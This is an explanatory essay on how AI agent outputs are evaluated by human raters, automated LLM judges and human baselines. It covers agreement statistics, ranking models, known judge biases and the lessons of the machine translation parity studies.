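# Human raters, automated judges and human baselines in the evaluation of AI agents

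## What human raters, automated judges and human performers each contribute

An evaluation gives an AI system a task and measures how well it did. If the task has a known answer, a program can check the result by comparing a figure with the correct one or by running tests on a piece of code. Much of the work that people give to digital agents (AI systems that carry out a task through software in many steps, such as browsing, editing files or writing code) has no such answer. For example, two good analysts will write different reports from the same data. A person, or a model used in place of one, has to judge the result.

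Suppose that a maker of cargo bicycles asks an agent whether it should start selling in Germany, and the agent returns a twelve-page market report. The report passes three checks described in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic. A groundedness check verifies that the retrieved sources support the report's claims. A coverage check looks for key facts that a good answer must include, here perhaps the main competitors and the safety rules. A source-quality check confirms that the agent relied on authoritative sources rather than whatever it retrieved first.

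A consultant who had to put her name on the report would still send it back. The market size on page one is correct and comes from a trade association, but it covers every electric bicycle sold in the country, and the client makes only one kind. The growth forecast starts from a year when buyers could claim a subsidy that has since ended. The client asked whether to enter the market, but the report lists considerations on both sides without making a recommendation.

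The checks test for properties that a good report has, but a bad report can have them too. Anthropic's guide adds that what counts as comprehensive depends on the purpose, so a market scan and the due diligence for an acquisition need different standards, and experts may disagree about whether a given synthesis is comprehensive. It therefore recommends frequently calibrating automated grading against the judgement of human experts.

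### Rating, performing and labelling

People do three jobs in an evaluation of AI agents, and these jobs are easy to confuse because the same professionals can do all three.

The consultant above is a human rater, a person who judges the quality of an output. She may see only the finished report, or also the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of what the agent saw and did. A human performer does the same task as the AI system so that an evaluator can compare the two results. A second consultant who writes his own report on the German market from the same brief is a performer. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of performers under stated conditions. People also supply the labels used to check or train an automated judge, which is any program that scores outputs in place of a person. Most automated judges are language models with a prompt that describes the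 job, and developers use the labels to check the judge and correct its prompt. For a learned judge, developers use the labels as training data to teach it to predict human ratings.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses human performers, human raters and an automated judge. Experienced professionals built the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request and a finished deliverable, which serves as the human baseline. Other experts from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Removing the labels blinded the raters, meaning that it hid who or what had produced each deliverable. The team also trained a grading model to make the same comparisons in the style of the experts.

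The practical reason to keep these jobs separate is that they fail in different ways. A careless rater gives wrong scores to the outputs she sees. A weak or hurried human performer makes the agent look better even though the agent hasn't changed, and careful raters can't detect this because they are correctly judging the agent's report to be better than a poor one. If people give an automated judge bad labels, it repeats their error on every output it scores, perhaps for months afterwards.

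The jobs also call for different people. A performer has to be able to produce the work, while a rater has to recognise good work even when it takes an approach she would not have taken. People who label outputs for an automated judge have to cover the range it will score, including bad outputs, because a judge trained only on competent reports has not learned what incompetent ones look like.

Comparing an agent with a human performer also determines what the evaluation measures. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write that machine learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They want the field to measure teams of people and AI systems instead, though they would keep standalone tests because these answer a different question. That seems right, and it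 limits what we can learn from a baseline. If an agent's report beats the unaided consultant's, we still don't know how good a report the consultant would have written with the agent's help.

### Scores, rubrics and pairwise comparisons

A rater, human or automated, can express a judgement in three forms.

An absolute score is a rating of one output by itself, either on a scale such as one to five or as a verdict such as "fit to send to the client". Such scores are useful because most users want to know whether the work is good enough. But each rater applies a personal standard. One consultant may give a four to a report that another would give a three, and the same consultant may mark more harshly after a run of excellent reports.

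A rubric is a written list of criteria against which the rater scores one output. For the bicycle report, it might include "the market size refers to cargo bicycles" and "the report ends with a recommendation". The evaluator then needs a rule for combining the criteria. Anthropic describes a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a rule that every criterion must pass, and mixtures of the two. Under a weighted total, neat formatting can make up for a wrong market size. Rubrics move part of the judgement from the rater to whoever writes the list. This makes the reasons for a score visible, but a flaw that the writer did not foresee won't lower the score. Raters can also still disagree when criteria are vague, because two raters will interpret "well argued" differently.

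In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. This means she doesn't need her own scale for scoring each output. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, which is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how ties were counted. With 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses, the win rate is 40% if only wins count, 50% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if a tie counts as a full win.

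A comparison shows which of two reports a rater prefers but not how good either one is, so both may be unusable or both excellent. To address this, Patwardhan and colleagues added an absolute judgement. They took one model's deliverables that had lost to the human expert's and asked other experts to label each one as catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), bad (unfit for use), acceptable but subpar, or in fact better than the human version. A win rate counts an "acceptable" loss and a "catastrophic" loss equally, though an employer would not. Comparative tests are needed to establish whether comparisons or absolute judgements are more dependable, and the answer may differ between tasks.

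### From comparisons to a ranking

With two systems the win rate is enough. With ten, few evaluators can afford to compare every pair equally often, and a system that happened to meet weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a positive number pᵢ, its strength, and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

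The evaluator estimates the strengths pᵢ that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, this means maximising the sum, over all ordered pairs, of wᵢⱼ × [ln pᵢ − ln(pᵢ + pⱼ)].

For example, if system A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B, and B wins 20 of 30 with C, the model estimates A's strength at three times B's and B's at twice C's. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, as do 60, 20 and 10, because only the ratios matter. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 6 out of 7 comparisons, or about 86%, even though nobody has compared the two. Many leaderboards report strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. A's three-to-one odds over B correspond to a difference of about 191 points.

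The prediction for A against C depends on the assumption that one number per system is enough. Suppose raters prefer A to B because of its layout, B to C because of its accuracy, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, and the fitted ranking will not show it. The model also needs a chain of comparisons that links all the systems, and it cannot give a finite strength to a system that never loses. The basic formula does not account for ties. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a rating system for online games that models draws, handles contests among more than two competitors and tracks the uncertainty in each skill estimate.

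### Measuring agreement

A ranking can only be as good as the judgements it is based on. The usual first test of those judgements is to have a second rater judge the same items independently and see how often, or how closely, the two raters agree. This is called inter-rater agreement.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because some agreement happens by chance and the amount varies. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give two reasons for this variation. The first is the number of categories. Raters who pick at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. The second is how unevenly the items are spread across the categories. If 95% of items belong in one category and two raters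 label at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement to expect by chance. Then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

The numerator is the raters' agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that. The evaluator calculates Aₑ from how often each rater uses each label, assuming that the two raters choose labels independently.

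If two raters each approve 80% of a set of reports, by chance both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. If the raters actually agree on 80% of the reports, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater had approved only half the reports, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

The drop from 80% to 0.375 is easier to understand from the counts. Out of 100 reports, both raters approved 70, both rejected 10, and they split on 20. At least one rater therefore rejected 30 reports, but they agreed on only 10 of those. For catching bad reports, that matters much more than their agreement on the 70 approvals.

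Artstein and Poesio argue that the level of kappa a study needs depends on its aims. They also cover related coefficients that model chance agreement differently or allow for more than two raters.

Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0, and they define the agreement between two ratings as one minus the distance between them. If one rater prefers the model's deliverable and another calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. The measure doesn't correct for chance, and two raters who chose at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and similar statistics, which do correct for chance, less directly applicable to ordered scores like these. That is true of plain kappa, which treats every mismatch alike, but weighted versions exist for ordered categories.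 Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients often suit such data better, though they are harder to interpret.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sources agree on an order, for instance how well an automated judge's ranking of five systems matches the experts'. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, so if the judge swaps two neighbouring systems, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks, is 0.9 for the same swap. Leniency affects neither coefficient, so a judge that adds two points to every score can have a perfect rank correlation with the experts, but it can't be used to decide which reports reach the pass mark. A judge can also rank systems correctly while often being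 wrong about single reports, because errors in both directions cancel when each system's score is an average over hundreds of tasks.

### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether raters give consistent judgements. Validity is whether those judgements reflect quality. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the material. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since raters who share a prejudice can agree on a wrong judgement.

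If two raters skim the bicycle reports and reward a crisp summary and a clean chart without opening any sources, they could reach a kappa of 1 and still approve the wrong market size every time. A program that searches the report for the names of five competitors is even more reliable, because it returns the same result every time. An evaluator can always raise agreement by replacing "is the advice sound?" with something any two people can count, but the new measure may track quality less well than the old one.

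Low agreement needs a closer look before anyone blames the raters. Artstein warns that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between items and between annotators, and he recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a scheme. For example, two consultants may agree on nearly every report but disagree on the few where one values caution and the other wants a decision. Better instructions will not remove that disagreement unless they also cover what the client wants.

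To test validity, an evaluator needs evidence other than more opinions of the same kind. She might give a specialist a full day to check the work against its sources, or wait to see what happened to clients who followed the advice. Whether ordinary preferences agree with such evidence has to be found by testing, and the answer affects everything built on those preferences, including learned judges. Developers train a learned judge on human ratings and then usually test it on more ratings from the same pool of people. If those people reward polish over substance, the judge learns to do so too, and it scores well on the test because the test labels contain the same mistake.

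## Deciding whether a person or a machine should judge

An evaluator can choose a judge separately for each quality, which is easier than choosing one for the whole evaluation. For the bicycle report, a program could look for the names of the main competitors, a language model could compare each figure with its source, and a consultant could decide whether the advice is sound. For each quality, the evaluator asks whether anyone could check it against the evidence the judge will have. She then measures, on a sample of real outputs, how well the automated judge agrees with people about that quality and how well those people agree with one another.

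### Naming the quality

Choosing the better of two reports involves many smaller judgments, and two judges can agree on most of them but still choose different reports. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 single attributes such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. When two models picked different winners, they still agreed about the single attributes 85.9% of the time. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the other more insightful, so they apparently disagreed about which attribute matters more. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes.

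An evaluator who collects only overall verdicts can't tell whether judges disagree about the report or about priorities. A better judge won't settle a disagreement about priorities.

The 85.9% is somewhat inflated because it excludes two models with severe position bias and any comparison in which a model changed its answer when the two responses swapped places. Agreement was also well below this average on some important attributes. Models that disagreed about the winner agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. These attributes usually have a right answer, so in about a third of those cases one of the two models was probably wrong.

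The exact wording of the question matters too, even for a current model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models judge explanations of denied requests. If a request fails for two reasons, an explanation that names only one is true but useless as advice, because fixing that one problem won't change the decision. The models rated each explanation on whether its reasons were true, on whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed, and on its general quality. An exact check showed which advice would have worked.

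The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the same texts, GPT-6 Luna, the strongest of the three judges, scored 0.97 when asked about the outcome and 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were true. It rated 84% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, so an evaluator who asked only whether each explanation was correct would have passed most of them. Asking one question also affected the answers to another. Luna's quality ratings scored 0.94 when it had just answered the outcome question and 0.89 when it answered the quality question alone, so it is safer to ask about one quality per call, at least while testing the judge.

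### Asking what evidence the judge will have

Agreement with a known answer is the easiest quality for a machine to judge. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), an expert reviewed a language model's decisions about whether answers to factual questions were consistent with the reference answers. The model identified every consistent answer, and it was right about 98.9% of the answers it called consistent.

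An answer key helps an automated judge less when it contradicts the answer the model would give on its own. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers for different ones and found that judges often graded by their own answers instead. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched the model's own answer, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions. The finding matters for anyone whose answer key contains recent changes, such as a safety rule that came into force last month. Altering a few reference answers in the test set will show whether a judge is using the key.

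Many tasks have no reference answer but do have a source that a judge can check the response against. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages as well, the same judge pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

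They then measured the effect on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge with the source beat every judge without it, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so a stronger model does not make up for a missing document.

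Giving the judge more material doesn't always help, though. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered it by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed most of the precision that the article had added, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways and a judge may treat the differences as errors. The three researchers work for a vendor, Hosho. They report openly that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set in advance. The effect of providing the source is large and appeared with all three judges, so I would trust it more than the finer design rules.

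A consultant who reads the bicycle report without opening the trade association's figures cannot know that those figures cover every electric bicycle in the country. If an evaluator gives the sources to the model but not to the consultant, any difference between their judgments may partly reflect the documents each one had.

### Measuring agreement on each quality

Even with good evidence, nobody can predict from the name of a quality how well a model will judge it. Finding out takes a small study that measures both how closely the judge agrees with a person and how closely two people agree with each other. Without the second measurement, an evaluator who sees a judge agree only moderately with people can't tell whether the judge is poor or people disagree about the quality.

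*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) reports both figures for 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models scored each answer on three rubrics. Task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify. The study calls the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, subjective. The figures below are correlations between pairs of scorers.

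| Rubric | Two people | A model and a person | Two models | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

The models came close to replacing a person on task quality but fell well short on the other two. Rating hallucinations appears to be subjective, even though whether an answer invents facts sounds like a factual question. People's ratings correlated at only 0.364, which suggests that the raters did not apply the rubric in the same way.

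An evaluator can easily get this comparison wrong by correlating the judge with the average of all three people. That raises the figure for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, so the judge appears to beat the human figure of 0.474. The average is easier to match because the three people's individual quirks partly cancel. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also ran a matched comparison, in which they held out one person and compared both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. The models still fell short on average, although the best one beat the human figure on task quality. The five judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old, and all five might have done better on a test in English.

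#### Literature reviews

Literature reviews are closer to what digital agents produce. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared drafts on topics they knew, taken from well-cited surveys of AI research. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts in random order and chose the first, the second, "tie" or "both bad" for literature coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. The study gathered about 3,000 such judgements on nine AI systems and a set of human-written drafts. Excluding ties, the AI systems won 23.0% of their comparisons with the human drafts on overall usefulness.

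The researchers then gave 500 of these comparisons to Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba, with a minimal prompt. The Spearman correlation between the ranking derived from its choices and the experts' ranking was 0.552 for literature coverage, 0.442 for support for claims, 0.467 for structure and 0.430 for research suggestions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model can judge whether a draft cites the expected papers but has difficulty judging synthesis.

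The rest of their data supports this split only weakly. On single comparisons, the model matched the experts slightly more often on research suggestions (62.0%) than on coverage (58.6%). Experts agreed with one another only 55.6% of the time on both suggestions and support for claims, compared with 83.3% on coverage, so any judge had little consensus to match on the harder qualities.

As a judge, Qwen3 would have been quite good at choosing between AI systems but useless for finding out whether any of them had caught up with people. The experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness, with an Elo rating of 1669 against 1449 for GPT-5.2, the best AI system. Qwen3 ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, at 310 against 2490 for GPT-5.2. Without the human drafts, the two published rankings put the nine AI systems in almost the same order. Only two pairs of neighbours change places,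 and the correlation is 0.97. With the human drafts included, the correlation between the published rankings is about 0.64. The reported figure for overall usefulness is 0.467, perhaps because it uses only the 500 sampled comparisons.

Newer models did better with the same plain prompt. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.72 on structure and 0.77 on both suggestions and overall usefulness, though only 0.37 on support for claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.70 on structure, 0.76 on suggestions, 0.81 on overall usefulness and 0.61 on support for claims. But a correlation over ten systems can be high even if the judge misplaces the human drafts, which is the error that matters most here. A judge that put all nine AI systems in the right order but moved the human drafts from first place to sixth would still reach 0.82.

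An evaluator who plans to compare AI work with human work has to test the judge on that comparison, because results from AI outputs alone do not apply to it. Expert-rated examples in the prompt also help. They raised Qwen3's correlation on overall usefulness to 0.792, a larger increase than randomly chosen examples produced.

### Why automated judges fail

Some failures happen because a source is missing, and supplying it fixes them. Failures with other causes need different fixes, so it helps to know the cause.

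#### The judge can't do the task

A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will grade on some other basis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% in settings where it could look up the law, but across the models, the legal reasoning in the written judgments was less than 40% accurate. When another language model graded the written work, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The study doesn't prove that the grader failed for the same reason as the candidates, but grading a legal judgment requires recognizing which argument decides the case.

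*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in work that depends on implied meaning. Five AI systems wrote one-sentence interpretations of what teachers had meant in interviews, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them. Its average scores for the five systems broadly followed the human ratings, but its scores for individual excerpts diverged from them, particularly when the meaning was non-literal. The researchers would use such a judge to drop weak models, but not to replace human raters. The human ratings covered only 60 interpretations, and the judge is several generations old.

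This cause should shrink as models improve, and there are signs that it does. On the outcome question in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97. Findings from weak judges therefore shouldn't be generalized to stronger ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 answers, and their scores had correlations of only 0.340 and 0.275 with human ratings. Those correlations are weak evidence about a model like Luna. Another result from the paper applies more widely. Both judges gave identical scores across three repeated runs for more than 90% of the answers, which shows that a judge can be reliable without being valid.

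#### The judge rewards the wrong features

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish errors, where the judge misjudges quality, from biases, where a feature unrelated to quality changes the verdict. To find biases, they started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For most style biases, they rewrote the worse answer to add a tempting feature, such as confident language or attractive formatting, and removed that feature from the better one. In other tests, they changed only the order of the answers or added a claim that most people preferred the worse one. They then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

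The share of verdicts that changed from right to wrong ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for a small model that its developers had trained as a judge. Length, position and formatting caused problems for most of the 18 judges, none of which dates from 2026. Even the 10.2% may overstate the bias, because 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong but 291 changed from wrong to right in the same tests. Some of these changes are probably due to instability rather than bias.

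An automated judge's preference for a feature is a problem only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) checked whether they do, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict.

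People chose the answer that flattered the user about half the time, while the prompted judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Reward models, which are learned judges that output a score for use in training, contradicted the human majority most often on vagueness and jargon, more than half the time. They contradicted it only about 15% of the time on list formatting, because people liked the lists too. This agreement doesn't show whether people are right to like lists, which may be a bias in human preferences.

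In a bicycle report, I would worry more about vagueness than length. A client can't act on a sentence like "the market shows significant potential across several segments", and a checker can't refute it. An evaluator can test her judge in an afternoon by taking ten good reports, replacing the specific claims with vague ones, and seeing how often the judge prefers the vague version.

#### The judge prefers work like its own

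Researchers have often reported that language models favour their own outputs, but this bias is hard to establish, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem with earlier tests. A fair test has to hold quality constant, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers or by comparing the judge's preferences with people's.

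Stopping a model from judging its own work is also not enough, because it may still favor models from the same family, as earlier studies have reported. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looked for this preference in a setup where no judge scored its own outputs, and the literature-review data contain a hint of it. Qwen3's overall ranking of the nine AI systems differed from the experts' ranking in only two places. Each change moved a Qwen system up, one past Claude Opus 4.5 and the other past OpenAI's research agent. The experts had given the two systems in each pair similar ratings, so this could be chance.

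Judges do not always favor their own outputs. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, removing each judge's ratings of its own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. That task had a precise question with a checkable outcome, so the judge's taste may have had less influence on the ratings. When an evaluation includes outputs from the judge's own model family, the simplest precaution is to repeat it with a judge from another family and see whether the ranking changes.

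#### Several judges make the same mistake

A panel of models looks like a remedy for all of these problems, and it would be one if the models made their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known better one. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To see what this does to a panel, write n for the number of judges and ρ for the average correlation between their errors. The panel then carries about as much independent information as

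n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. For these three it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than the average member. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the average accuracy was 71% and the majority managed only 68%.

Using frontier models from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three models from Google's Gemini family. More independent judges are only useful if they are also accurate. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of the three strong models alone.

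Larger panels have the same problem, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Shared errors also distort statistical tests. Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. They then compared a test that treats every vote as a separate observation with one that treats each pair of answers as one observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only under the first test. An evaluator who uses ten judges on 100 tasks therefore has 100 observations rather than 1,000.

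The three-rubric table above also shows that models can agree with each other on subjective qualities without agreeing with people. On linguistic acceptability, two models agreed with each other as closely as two people did, but a model and a person agreed much less closely. Averaging the scores of more models moved the result closer to the models' shared judgment but no closer to the human scores. In the literature-review study, two language models agreed with each other at least about 74% of the time on every quality, even where the experts disagreed with them. Agreement between models is useful for finding unstable items, but only people or outside evidence can show that the models are right.

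### When a model is as good as an expert

Human judgment is an imperfect standard. The experts who compared literature reviews often disagreed about research suggestions, and two raters' scores for linguistic acceptability had a correlation of only 0.357. A model may well be a better choice than a single tired expert.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with human experts as a judge of research reports written by an AI system. The experts were 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Five of them judged each of ten pairs of reports, without knowing which method had produced which report. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of the 50 judgements, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model also matched the majority's choice on 8 of the 10 pairs.

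A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without knowing more than they do, simply by being more consistent. Suppose each expert picks the report that most experts would favour with probability 0.7. Two experts then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, exactly as observed. A judge that always picks the favoured report agrees with a single expert 70% of the time, so GPT-5.5 came close to the best possible score. A consistent judge that follows the consensus is still valuable because it can replace one expert's opinion at a small fraction of the cost.

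However, the sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% (54% to 80%) includes the experts' own 58%. The result also covers only one kind of document. All the reports came from AI systems, so it does not cover the comparison that went so badly wrong with literature reviews. Artiles and colleagues call for a larger expert evaluation.

The other usual arguments for automated judges are that people tire and miss details. Both are plausible, since a person reading her fifteenth market report of the day will probably check fewer footnotes than she did in the first, and a model does not tire. But none of the studies above measured either effect. Evaluators can easily measure both by showing each rater a few reports twice, early and late in the session, and by planting some known errors. They can then run the automated judge on the same reports for a fair comparison. The choice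 of raters also matters, because crowd workers without the relevant expertise can do worse than a simple automatic metric.

Many of the remaining cases depend on cost. A team that tests a new version of its agent every night can't hire consultants every night, which is one reason to train a grader on expert judgements, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for their benchmark of professional tasks. The team can still have consultants judge a sample on the qualities where the automated judge is weakest. Evidence on the strongest current models as judges is still thin and mixed. They do very well on some precise questions, but they share many of the errors they still make.

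### Which judge for which quality

| Quality | Better judge | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | Automated judge | Good for short factual answers, but judges may ignore a reference that contradicts what they believe |
| Support for a claim in a document | Automated judge that can see the document | Moderate: a large effect with three judges, from authors who work for a vendor |
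| Factual correctness with no source or reference | Neither as it stands; give the judge sources or ask a specialist to check | Good evidence that models are weak without a source, little on how people do under the same conditions |
| Order of several AI systems by overall usefulness | Automated judge, checked against a sample of expert judgements | Moderate: close agreement on nine systems, with one judge model |
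| AI work compared with human work | Experts who know the topic | One very large failure, from a 2025 model with a minimal prompt |
| Structure and research suggestions | Experts who know the topic, several per item | Mixed: newer models come much closer, and experts often disagree about suggestions |
| Natural language and cultural fit | People who speak the language | Moderate: eight languages and three raters per answer, but some of the judges are old |
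| Legal reasoning and implied meaning | Experts | Weak: one study of each, both with older models |
| Usefulness when answers differ in length, vagueness or flattery | People, with instructions to look past style | Moderate for models up to 2025, little for current ones |
| Preference between two AI-written research reports | A strong automated judge or a single expert | Weak: 10 pairs and 50 judgements |

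## Choosing the raters and the form of the comparison

An evaluator who uses human raters has to decide which people to ask, what to show them and what form their answers should take. The best evidence on these choices comes from machine translation, where several teams collected new judgements of the same translations under different conditions. The translation systems are long out of date, but the findings about raters have aged better because they depend on how people read and compare texts.

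### The 2018 claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set.

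Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Three workers rated each item. The team converted each worker's scores to standard deviations above or below that worker's average, so that strict and lenient workers counted equally. The team also mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them. The best system's average of 69.0 points was not significantly different from the professional translations' 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings of each.

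This was a careful evaluation by the standards of its time, and it was sensitive enough to place the new system well above the best system from the previous year's main competition, which averaged 62.3. But when parity is defined as the absence of a significant difference, a weak test makes it easier to get the result the team hopes for, whereas in most research it makes it harder. Hurried or unqualified raters add noise, which can hide a real difference and so produce a finding of parity. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checking that the confidence interval rules out a difference that large.

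### Judging the same translations again

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with at least three years of experience. The translators saw both versions together and chose the better one or called a tie. They judged some isolated sentences and some whole articles, all originally written in Chinese.

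Four of the translators saw only the English and judged which version was better written. They significantly preferred the human translation even on isolated sentences, choosing it in 106 of the 172 comparisons that were not ties. Four others also saw the Chinese and judged accuracy. They had no significant preference on isolated sentences, where they chose the human translation in 86 of 189 such comparisons, but they significantly preferred it on whole articles, choosing it in 104 of 178. Seeing a whole article lets raters notice inconsistencies between sentences. In one article, for example, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places.

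This result depended on letting the expert raters read the whole article. Until they could, they found no difference in accuracy, even with pairwise comparisons and original Chinese texts.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined the source texts and the raters' expertise. About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations. They read the sentences in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences.

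The table below shows the result of each change. The percentages come from *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper that extended both studies. The other figures are TrueSkill scores, where higher is better. In every row, the human translation had a statistically significant lead only in the last column.

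| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From isolated sentences to whole articles (professional translators judging accuracy) | Machine 49.5%, human 41.4%, ties 9.1% | Machine 37.0%, human 52.0%, ties 11.0% |
| From texts first written in English to texts first written in Chinese (all five raters) | Machine 1.06, human 0.77 | Machine 1.20, human 1.94 |
| From non-experts to professional translators (texts first written in Chinese) | Machine 0.94, human 1.32 | Machine 1.20, human 2.25 |

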